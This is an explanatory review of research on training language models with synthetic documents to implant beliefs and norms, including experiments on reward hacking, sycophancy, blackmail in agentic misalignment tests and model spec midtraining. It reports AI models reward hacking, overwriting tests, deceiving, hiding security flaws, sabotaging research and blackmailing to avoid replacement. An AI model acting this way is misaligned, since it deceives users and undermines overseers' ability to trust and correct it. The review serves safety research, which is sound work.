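Larger models were no more resistant to the implanted beliefs than smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in the egregious claims stayed about the same from Claude 3 Haiku to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed level or increased with size in open models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Training some models on a description of SDF before applying the method to them made no difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers do not claim that the results will hold for much more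 capable ones.

A norm about reporting fits more easily with what a model has already learned than a new law of gravity does, and a developer that has adopted the norm can describe it truthfully. Claims about the model itself are more likely to cause difficulty. A document saying that the company's agents never hide a failure could contradict a lot of text in which AI systems hide failures.

### Believing and playing along

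A model can pass several of these tests by playing along. Slocum and colleagues gave the false account to a model that had not been trained on it and told the model to pretend the account was true. It did well on open-ended questions and on choices between the true and false answers, though its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that putting the false account in the system prompt worked as well as SDF, or better, for plausible claims. If a model can match the trained one without learning anything new, these questions measure willingness to go along with a claim at least as much as they measure belief.

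The pressure tests are better, but they depend on how the model weighs competing instructions. A model told to pretend, and then told to say what it really thinks, might treat the second instruction as part of the pretence. With SDF, the prompt contains no instruction to pretend, so role-play is a less natural explanation for the results, though the model could still have learned a role during training. Wang and colleagues suggest a harder test, which is to train the model itself to tell implanted falsehoods from its real knowledge and see whether it succeeds.

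Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The model could recognize the notice when asked about it, but the notice weakened only the egregious beliefs. When the researchers instead trained on chats whose system prompt told the model to pretend the claim was true, and then removed that prompt for testing, the belief did not take hold. They suggest that the model learned to play a part without changing how it ordinarily answers. The result with the notices is encouraging for corpora that include obvious fiction, because labeling a document as unreal doesn't by itself stop a model from learning from it. A story that reads as an instruction to act a character might work less well.

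Behaviour can also change without much belief. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, a system prompt told the model to hide security flaws in users' code. The documents claimed that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model almost always rejected this claim in the side-by-side test, but it sometimes added the comment anyway when writing code. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so the effect doesn't seem specific to SDF. Still, the experiment shows that a model can act on a claim it would call false on reflection. Conversely, Jose and Stastny found beliefs that did well on tests of this kind but failed to steer later training.

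### The constitution as documents and as chats

Slocum and colleagues studied only factual claims. Kutasov and colleagues' work is closer to using SDF for seeding, because they wanted Claude to learn a constitution. When they compared documents with question-and-answer versions, they used several sets of documents that presented the constitution's contents differently. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, others what Claude tends to do, and others what Claude prefers.

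Documents led to better recall than chats for every style, and they also did better on a test for made-up claims about the constitution. The researchers attribute this to how models learn. Models get most of their knowledge from documents during pretraining, while chat training mainly teaches them how to use that knowledge. A new document about Claude's values is therefore in a form the model is used to learning facts from, whereas a chat may also teach it to make things up.

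This explanation fits the results, since documents helped most where the test measured knowledge. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand the difference, and the loss mask could also be the cause.

Training on chats can change more than a model's direct answers. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected the models' results on a test for gender bias.

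### Knowing a norm and holding it

Norms differ from facts about baking temperatures because a model is meant to follow them as well as believe them. "The developer wants agents to report missing work" is a fact about the developer. A model could believe it firmly, defend it in a debate and represent it internally as true, and still invent the table of passing tests. Tests of factual belief can therefore show whether a model knows the norm, but finding out whether it has adopted the norm requires observing its conduct.

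While training Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the first models it midtrained on documents could name the traits in the master text but did not reliably show them in conversation. To test recall, the team asked abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and had another model score each point in the answer from 0 to 2 according to how well it matched one of the traits. Midtraining on documents raised these scores much more than fine-tuning on chats alone. Behaviour improved only with later versions of the training.

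Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between recall and behavior when they compared experimental models trained on different mixes and amounts of documents about the constitution, then on a small set of general chats. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. The researchers conclude that the models had internalized some of the content rather than merely reciting it.

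Both findings could be true if knowing a norm is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. The correlation may not mean that better recall improves conduct, because the models differed in how much text they had trained on, and more text could improve each separately. Kutasov and colleagues also report that later RL improved factual recall but not the open-ended scores, and they cannot fully explain why. A recall test is therefore most useful for catching failures early. If a model cannot state what the honest-reporting norm requires, the documents have probably not worked, but a model that answers perfectly may still break the norm when the test server is down.

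The documents can also teach a model about a character it does not fully identify with. Kutasov and colleagues found that answers to the same open-ended questions differed depending on whether they asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". They interpret this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the Claude persona. Adding high-quality chats with answers in line with the constitution did not close the gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

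An experiment suggests that the name a prompt gives a model can affect how it behaves. In a scenario where an AI agent has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called the agent Claude than when it used another name chosen at random, though it still sabotaged the research fairly often under its own name. Documents about what Claude values may therefore have less effect on a model that an operator has renamed, or that has slipped into another role, unless they also change how it expects AI systems in general to behave.

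## From description to behaviour without demonstrations

If documents can change how a model expects AI systems to behave, they may also change what the model itself does. For example, a model trained on the accountants' newsletter might begin to name the ledgers it could not open, even if it had never practised reporting its own work.

### Applying a description to oneself

Out-of-context reasoning means acting on something learned in training that the prompt does not mention. When a training document describes how some AI system behaves, the model also has to treat the description as applying to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with a Brad Pitt who has lost his memory and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He would not look for the medicine until he suspected that the article was about him.

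They also tested whether models could connect facts from separate documents. Some documents stated that an invented company, Latent AI, makes Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, but none linked the company to German. The researchers then asked in English how Latent's assistant would answer a question. Across all seven chatbots, the best model performed the right task only 9% of the time, though GPT-3 answered in German on most inputs with one version of the prompt. Developers should therefore probably name the model and describe its behaviour in the same document. Word order may matter too, because a model trained on "a is b" did not become more likely to complete "b is" with a.

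In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) distinguish two points at which this reasoning could happen. A model could store a description and apply it when a relevant prompt arrives, or it could work out the consequences during training and store those. In either case, the model doesn't need to write the reasoning down, so people monitoring its written reasoning could miss it.

Models can also infer a description from behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained to choose the riskier of two options then called themselves risky. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained a model on descriptions of several chatbots, then trained it to reply like one of them, Axolotl, which uses words beginning with vowels. The model learned the behaviour more readily than one that had not seen the descriptions.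 As training continued, it largely stopped identifying itself as the other chatbots but kept identifying itself as Axolotl.

### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why descriptions might affect behaviour. To predict the next word of a story or a forum thread, a model has to represent what the people in it want and believe. A chat is also a text with characters, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. On this account, post-training mainly refines the model's picture of that character. Both a transcript of the Assistant admitting a failure and a newsletter describing such an admission are therefore evidence about the character.

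The researchers give an example of a trait that probably came from reading. They wrote the first line of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which was about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal. They also cite work showing that a model's internal features for traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm are active when it reads about people with those traits, and that artificially strengthening these features makes the Assistant behave the same way.

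Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, particularly whether a model might have goals that do not belong to any character it plays. The account predicts the direction in which documents should change a model, but not how much text this would take or how well the change would withstand later training.

### Documents about a Claude that cheats

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether descriptions could change a model's tendency to reward hack, which means earning a high reward through actions that violate the intent of a request. For example, a model reward hacks if it invents a table of passing tests and the grader accepts it. For their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, neither of which demonstrated a hack.

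The anti-hacking set contained four claims: Claude puts the user's intent above all else, it never reward hacks, Anthropic's training environments are secure against hacks, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. The pro-hacking set reversed all four and added three more linking the pursuit of reward to hacking. This made it larger (149.9 million tokens, compared with 92.3 million), but most of the change in behaviour occurred within the first 59 million tokens of training. Terms related to AI and reward hacking were about equally common in both sets, so exposure to the vocabulary cannot easily explain why the models behaved differently.

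The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set and gave them three tests. In each test, the model could reason in a scratchpad that the prompt described as hidden from oversight.

- In the first test, the model worked with files on tasks that invited a hack. One asked for a persuasive phone review, and the model could exaggerate the phone's features or ignore reported problems.
- The second test measured political sycophancy. Users described their background and politics, then asked the model to choose between two political statements.
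- The third test was a set of Python problems. The model could see the grading code, including a flaw that let it replace the test with one that always passes. Comments in the code pointed out the flaw.

The table shows results from the file tasks, where the prompt included a few examples of good conduct. "XL" is from an internal series of models of different sizes, and "Haiku" is the base model of a small Claude.

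| Measure | No documents | Anti-hacking documents | Pro-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Some of the hacking criteria were loose, such as whether an answer used pretentious language, so the rates include some harmless answers. The pattern had exceptions. The pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking in the L model, which the researchers could not explain. The anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in the S model, which strayed from the task in 10–15% of its answers with or without documents.

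The anti-hacking documents made the XL model hack less but reason about reward more. The researchers attribute the increase to documents that describe serving the user as the best way to maximize reward. The model seems to have learned to focus on reward as well as to behave as recommended.

### What post-training left of the effect

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models several kinds of post-training. The lightest was RL that rewarded only the correct answer format. After this, models trained on pro-hacking documents hacked more on the file tasks, deceived more and gave more sycophantic answers. Those trained on anti-hacking documents hacked less and were less sycophantic, but their rate of deception did not change. Attempts to overwrite the Python test remained rare, at 0.09% after pro-hacking documents, 0.02% without documents and 0.01% after anti-hacking documents. Only the pro-hacking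 model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

The researchers also tried more realistic post-training, either supervised learning on conversations or RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Both removed the worst effects. Test overwriting fell to zero or to within error of zero, and the increase in deception disappeared except under one version of the RL, where deceptive reasoning was 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

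Some of the milder effects remained. After every form of post-training, pro-hacking models still hacked slightly more on the file tasks, though some of these differences may be noise. Anti-hacking models still hacked less after RL, but not after supervised learning. After supervised learning on Anthropic's production data, neither set of documents had a significant effect on political sycophancy. After the other forms of post-training, either the pro-hacking documents still increased it or the anti-hacking documents still decreased it, with no clear pattern.

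Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised learning erased more than RL because it trains the model on answers from other sources, while RL trains it on answers it writes itself. They applied the two separately, and expect that using one after the other, as developers do, would erase even more.

The documents can still matter when their effect on behaviour is weak. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on the documents and then gave them supervised training for helpfulness, after which all the models rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then trained them in a toy RL environment whose grader accepted hacks as well as proper solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those trained earlier on pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often.

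When the model had to answer immediately, without first recalling the documents in its scratchpad, the effect on sycophancy still appeared after both kinds of RL but not after supervised learning. Models trained on the documents also scored lower at the end of RL and solved fewer Python problems.

Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They trained on a lot of text about one subject, all at the end of pretraining, so the results provide little evidence about what a few such articles among ordinary web pages would do.

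### Stories about AIs that behave well

Anthropic later tried the same approach to make models safer. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail partly because they fell back on what they had learned about AI from fiction. If so, training models on better fiction should help.

To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that follow the principles in Claude's constitution. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. They then gave the model general chat training, and gave a comparison model the chat training alone. The model trained on the stories took harmful actions significantly less often in the agentic misalignment evaluation. However, the comparison model was not trained on any extra fiction, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference depended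 on the stories being about well-behaved AIs.

Larger corpora had larger effects. Training on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, again followed by general chat training, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison of corpora of different sizes, a mixture of over 300 million tokens reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. The smaller corpora had a slightly different composition, though the researchers do not think this mattered much. Even in the best result, the model still blackmailed someone in almost a fifth of runs, so Anthropic needed other training as well.

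The researchers also added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, that narrate a character's thoughts and feelings. The AI in these stories sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays composed in difficult conversations, many of which simply involve a demanding user. Models trained with the stories had 1.3 to 3 times fewer failures on blackmail and related tests than models trained only on the earlier documents. The idea was that narration can show how a character reaches a decision as well as what it does. In the honest-reporting case, a story could show an agent noticing how easily it could invent the table and considering who would rely on it.

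Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well. Some of the gain could also have come from training on more text, since larger corpora generally worked better.

These results may differ from those of Hu and colleagues, whose documents lost most of their effect after supervised training, because Kutasov and colleagues used only a small set of general chats at this stage and their documents described conduct compatible with those chats. Training a model to be a good assistant would be more likely to undo the effect of documents about a Claude that cheats. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement persisted through later RL.

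### A test with animal welfare

Safety is a difficult subject for such experiments because developers already train for it extensively. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals because post-training mostly neglects it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Most were memos, abstracts and reports in which attention to animal welfare leads to better results. Many cited invented research as evidence that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings.

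The researchers measured compassion with ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects such as moving a colony of urban foxes or spraying a cornfield. A second model graded each answer as pass or fail on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considered the animals' interests or offered a less harmful alternative.

Researchers compared training the chat version of Llama on about 2,500 documents with training it on a similar number of questions and answers expressing concern for animals. They then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

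| Unrelated examples trained on afterwards | ANIMA score, documents | ANIMA score, questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The large initial gap does not show that the document format was responsible, because the document model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer model from only 0.19 million. The documents were much longer, and the loss for the chats covered only the assistant's answers. The question-and-answer model's score also rose by 11 points during the unrelated training, which the researchers attribute to differences in format between the two sets of chats. Some of the score evidently reflects skill at answering questions. In a separate experiment, ordinary instruction training alone raised the base model's score from about 10% to between 17% and 20%.

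Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that later training removes the advantage of documents, but this comparison shows only that the models taught compassion for animals through documents and through chats ended up level. In another experiment, the researchers used a better control, a model trained on documents written by the same method about urban density, a subject with similar political associations. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the animal-welfare model still scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for the urban-density model. The documents therefore seem to have had a lasting effect, even though they no longer had an advantage over chats about animals.

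The animal-welfare model's answers to a separate set of questions also showed more compassion towards people, although its documents never mentioned humans. This suggests the model had learned more than a habit of bringing up animals. The evidence is modest, because these were short tests of a small model whose answers were sometimes incoherent.

In another experiment, the researchers trained base models on 5,400 documents that either attributed compassion to AI assistants or praised concern for animals without mentioning AI. As the persona account predicts, the documents about AI assistants had a noticeably larger effect. Those documents also described AI systems recommending humane options, which is close to what a model has to do in ANIMA.

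The scores depended on which model had written the documents. With the same template, documents by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, those by Claude Haiku 4.5 to 38.4%, and those by xAI's Grok-4-Fast to 37.3%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that models trained for broad instruction-following write better documents of this kind. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so it may have favoured models that had picked up its own way of discussing animals. The researchers have not yet checked its grades against human experts' grades.

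### Belief, character or familiarity

A change in behaviour after document training has at least three possible explanations. The model may have come to believe something about AI systems and applied it to itself. Its assistant character may have changed, regardless of what it believes about other systems. Or the documents may have made a subject more familiar, so the model thinks of it more often. An agent trained on the newsletter could report missing ledgers because it expects agents to do so, because it has become more honest, or because it now thinks of missing ledgers more often.

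These experiments do little to show whether the documents changed the model's beliefs or its character. Hu and colleagues' documents were about Claude, so a model could have learned that Claude cheats and behaved as it believed Claude would, or it could have become more willing to cheat under any name. To test this, researchers could rename the trained model and ask it to predict what other AI systems would do. If training had changed its predictions but not its conduct under the new name, belief would be the better explanation. Kutasov and colleagues' questions about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think come close to this test, but they measure stated values rather than conduct. The persona account also makes the distinction less clear, because a belief about the Assistant is part of how the model plays that character.

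Familiarity is easier to test, by training models on documents that take opposite sides on the same subject. Hu and colleagues did this, and Tice and colleagues did something similar during pretraining with documents about aligned and misaligned AIs. Hu and colleagues' two sets of documents moved reward hacking in opposite directions, which familiarity alone cannot easily explain, though it may account for some of the extra reasoning about reward. The stories about well-behaved AIs were not compared with stories about badly behaved ones. The urban-density documents controlled for style but not for familiarity with animals, and answers on ANIMA get credit for mentioning animal welfare when the question does not.

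An informal experiment on a model from the Qwen family shows how hard the explanations are to separate. *Research note on negated reward hacking* (2026) compared documents describing particular hacks with copies that included warnings that the content was false. After training on either set, the model mentioned the hacks more often. During later RL on flawed coding problems, both versions cheated at similar rates, while models without document training did not learn to cheat. However, each group had only two RL runs, and the models without document training spent much of RL learning to keep their reasoning short, so they may have had less opportunity to discover a hack.

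Either familiarity with cheating or belief in the documents' claims could explain why the warnings made little difference. The note cites Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that training on documents that call a claim false can eventually make a model believe it, an effect known as negation neglect. The models mostly ignored the hacks described in the documents and used a simpler one, writing the expected test answers directly into their code.

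## How seeded norms change what later demonstrations teach

In most experiments so far, only general chat training followed the documents. Seeding adds demonstrations of the conduct the documents describe. A model trained on the accountants' newsletter, for example, would then train on transcripts in which an agent reports a dead test server. If seeding works, the newsletter changes what the model learns from those transcripts, so that the model later also mentions the ten interviews it could not open.

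### Model spec midtraining, step by step

Li and colleagues call their version of seeding "model spec midtraining". They generate a varied set of documents that discuss a spec, then train a base model on these documents before general instruction tuning. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of their post, they point out that a Llama model learns that it is Llama only during instruction tuning. It therefore has no identity to connect the documents to while it trains on them.

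The researchers next do alignment fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate the spec. They then test the model in situations unlike those conversations and compare it with models trained on only the documents, only the demonstrations, or neither.

### Two values from the same cheeses

The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues is the simplest case. They used chat transcripts in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, for American things or simply for those cheeses.

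The researchers wrote two specs that endorsed the same cheese preferences but explained them differently, one by the value of affordable, accessible things and the other by the value of American culture. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, and then trained both on identical transcripts.

The researchers tested both values on topics other than cheese. For affordability, they asked about items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and counted how often the model preferred the cheaper option. For the American value, they asked for opinions on economic and cultural questions. Each copy generalized towards the value in its own documents, and the result held across four training runs. The difference must have come from the documents, since the transcripts were identical.

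The documents alone could have done this by making one model favour low prices and the other favour America. To check, the researchers trained further copies on the documents and general instructions but not the cheese transcripts. These copies also leaned towards their values, but less than the copies trained on the transcripts as well. The transcripts therefore seem to have strengthened the values, even though those values don't appear in them.

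### A Bayesian example

An idealized calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three rules that the assistant might be following, and documents about affordability change those probabilities.

| Rule | Before the documents | After the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer affordable things | 10% | 60% |
| Prefer American things | 10% | 5% |
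| Prefer these particular cheeses | 80% | 35% |

The cheese transcripts fit all three rules equally well, so each rule gives them the same probability, q. For the model that trained on the documents, Bayes' rule gives

P(affordable | transcripts) = 0.60q / (0.60q + 0.05q + 0.35q) = 0.60

The q cancels, so the posterior equals the prior. Without the documents, the same transcripts would leave the probability of affordability at 10%. More cheese transcripts would not raise it, because they would only change q.

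This version cannot explain why the documents did less on their own, because the transcripts don't change any of the probabilities. To explain that, we need to add a fourth possibility, that the assistant has no such preferences. Suppose this possibility starts at 80% and the three rules share the remaining 20% in the proportions above, which puts affordability at 2%. The documents lower the fourth possibility to 60% and raise affordability to 24%. An assistant without preferences would pick the favoured cheese only half the time, so it would match 20 transcripts in a row about once in a million tries. The transcripts therefore nearly eliminate the fourth possibility and spread its probability across the three rules. The table shows the probability that the assistant prefers affordable things.

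| | No cheese transcripts | Cheese transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2% | 10% |
| Documents about affordability | 24% | 60% |

The documents add 22 points without the transcripts and 50 points with them. The extra 28 points are an interaction, meaning the two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The model learns from the transcripts that the assistant has some preference of this kind, and from the documents which preference it is.

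Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole characters. They argue that pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas that the Assistant might have. Each training example raises the weight of the personas that would have given the reply it contains and lowers the weight of the others. After training, the model still has a distribution over personas, so the prompt can shift it further.

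This account explains emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code without being asked for it can go on to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who inserts security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious than a competent assistant is. The wider misbehaviour does not appear if the prompts in the training data request insecure code, because an obedient assistant would then write it too. This technique, called inoculation prompting, changes how well each persona explains the examples, P(labels | rule), whereas seeding leaves the examples unchanged and changes the prior probability of each persona, P(rule).

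Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in, so any advantage of putting the documents before the demonstrations must come from how training works in practice. For instance, document training can damage chat skills that a model has already learned.

### Repeating the cheese experiment

If documents change what demonstrations teach, repetitions of the cheese experiment should show the interaction. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for it in six open models. They trained each model on the affordability documents, the America documents or neither, and then either included or left out the cheese transcripts. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the interaction is

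[T(documents and transcripts) − T(transcripts only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

In the invented example, this is (60 − 10) − (24 − 2) = 28 points. The table gives the measured values, with T on a scale from 0 to 1 and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
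| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly positive, one is marginal and five are indistinguishable from zero. The model with the largest effect for affordability showed none for America, and vice versa. Baines and colleagues found stronger evidence that the documents spread their value directly, whether or not the model had seen the transcripts. The OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo models trained on the America documents expressed the value more strongly without the transcripts than with them, whereas in the Bayesian example the transcripts strengthen it.

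The repetition was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and each condition had only one training run. It still weakens the general conclusion from the cheese experiment. Documents can clearly push a model towards a value, but there is mixed evidence that they do so by changing how the model interprets demonstrations.

### A shipping office with two motives

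Baines and colleagues also built a larger test of ambiguous demonstrations, set in an invented world so that models would bring few associations to it. The model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could follow a charter, which means first checking whether a crew is qualified and then favouring those that have had the least work that year, without considering cost. Or the clerk could maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

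The researchers produced a set of documents for each motive. A planning model, which was not given either rule, chose the titles, audiences and summaries. Other models then wrote each document twice, once for the charter motive and once for the profit motive. Many documents worked through a particular assignment, so they included written examples of the conduct as well as descriptions of it.

Each version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, was trained on one of the two document sets, about 47.5 million tokens repeated four times. After instruction tuning, each was trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice of crew. In test cases where the motives led to different choices, the version trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.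 The difference is much larger than those in the cheese repetition, although most conditions here also had a single training run.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the clerk acted on the opposite motive from the one in the documents. The charter model now followed the charter in only 13% of test cases, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew in 46%.

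The Bayesian account predicts a reversal this large. The 8,028 ambiguous demonstrations provide no evidence for either motive, so only the other 164 can shift the odds. Suppose that the documents leave the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the charter, and that a clerk with either motive makes the other's choice one time in ten. One contrary demonstration then brings the odds to even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 against. The profit model kept its motive better than this calculation would suggest, perhaps because ordinary text had already taught it that cheaper is better.

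In conversation, the charter model seemed the same with and without the contrary demonstrations. In both cases, it could recall the charter's clauses, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about equally often. A developer who only questioned the model would have missed the change.

### Chats about the spec, tests with blackmail

Cheese and shipping clerks are convenient topics because researchers can make the demonstrations perfectly ambiguous. Li and colleagues also tried model spec midtraining on a safety problem, using the agentic misalignment evaluation. They wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage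 the model to accept that parts of its existence will not last.

The demonstrations were single exchanges between a user and an assistant whose answers followed the spec. In the test, the model instead used tools over many steps, and behaving well meant accepting its own replacement.

The main comparison was with a method based on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an earlier technique whose demonstrations include the assistant's written reasoning about the spec. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions in two open models. It also includes figures from Baines and colleagues, who later retested the released models.

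| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The last two rows differ only in the documents, so comparing them shows what seeding added. On Qwen2.5 the effect is very large. Baines and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the models themselves, with harmful behaviour at 44% without the documents and 6% with them. On Qwen3 the demonstrations had already removed most of the harmful behaviour. The documents halved what was left in the original results, but reduced it by only about three points in the retest. Li and colleagues write that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the combination,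 which is fair for Qwen2.5 but too strong for Qwen3.

In another comparison, both models did better when trained on documents followed by demonstrations without written reasoning than when trained on demonstrations with reasoning. Developers may want to avoid training on a model's reasoning because they read it to find out what the model is doing, and training it to look good could make it less informative. Documents can teach the reasons without dictating how the model should think on a particular task. Adding documents helped at every amount of demonstration data that Li and colleagues tried, though on Qwen3 the advantage largely disappeared when there were many demonstrations with reasoning.

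In these experiments, Li and colleagues started with models that had already been through instruction tuning, instead of training on the documents first as is usual, because they wanted to know whether the method could improve models like those in use. A reader of their post had argued that the order could matter a great deal. In the reader's view, a model that already has a sense of itself might learn from the documents that people want it to display certain traits, and pretend to have them. A base model has no self to protect, so it would be more likely to take the documents as a description of the assistant it will become. The researchers broadly agreed, but added that a sufficiently capable model might later work out that the documents were synthetic even if it had seen them early. They suggest making the documents more realistic and varied. Their experiments do not show whether either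 model was pretending.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

A developer who writes a spec has to decide how much to explain. Li and colleagues attribute some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution to this choice. The argument for explaining more is that a model can work out what to do in a new situation if it knows what a rule is for. The opposing argument is that values are vague, and a longer list of explicit rules leaves less to interpretation.

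The researchers compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave the rules and the behaviour they required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on documents about each spec, then on demonstrations with written reasoning. The amount of training text was the same for all three, so it cannot explain differences in the results.

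Both the reasons and the subrules reduced harmful actions compared with the plain rules. The researchers studied the models' written reasoning and found that training on the plain rules had introduced what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
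| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The norm about honest failure could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model has learned only the rule "never hand over incomplete work as if it were finished". An agent about to be replaced mid-project might lock its successor out of the files, arguing that the handover would break this rule. The newsletter's reason for the rule is that people act on what an agent gives them. An agent that knew this could see that a note listing the unfinished parts would satisfy the rule. A subrule about handovers would also prevent the mistake, but only if someone had thought to write it.

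This difference may explain why reasons did better than subrules against policy misuse. A subrule settles one more case, while a reason excludes a whole class of readings, including some that nobody foresaw. The comparison is narrow, covering five rules, two related models and one family of tests. The researchers also identified policy misuse from the models' written reasoning, which may omit some influences on their decisions. Both additions helped, so these results are no reason for a developer to use only one.

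Demonstrations can also teach a model reasons. As described earlier, Kutasov and colleagues found that transcripts resembling their tests worked much better when the assistant discussed its values. About 85 million tokens of such transcripts reduced harmful actions to around 1%. They got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of quite different chats, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution. The assistant in these chats is never tempted itself and uses no tools. The model trained on them also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of alignment.

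Training on scenarios close to the tests also made a low misbehaviour score weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The advice chats gave the researchers another reason to teach the constitution through documents. They hoped that if a model already had a detailed picture of Claude's character, demonstrating a few of its traits would bring out the rest.

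### Good traits for Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a similar combination on Gemini 3 Flash, a far more capable model than the Qwen ones. The documents were forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers set in a world where Gemini has the desired traits. For the chats, a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented a situation where a trait would matter and turned it into a user's message. The team first collected an ordinary answer to the message, with no mention of the traits. If that answer was full of platitudes, they could rewrite the message so that a good reply had to address its details.

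Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered with the relevant trait in its system prompt, and was told not to exaggerate the trait or mention the list. The team removed the system prompt before training, so Gemini 3 Flash had to learn to behave this way without being told to. Every chat was a single exchange, and in most of them the user asked for difficult advice.

Four evaluations tested the model in situations that differed from these chats.

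- In a test of delusions, the model acts as a therapist, and another model plays a client whose delusions grow over many turns. The question is whether the therapist ends up endorsing them.
- A test called ODCV gives an agent a strong incentive to meet a target, and checks whether it breaks the constraints on its work.
- The team used the agentic misalignment evaluation to look for harmful actions such as leaking information.
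- In the last test, an auditing model has five turns to make the model violate a particular trait. Before each turn it decides whether to increase the pressure, ease off or try something else.

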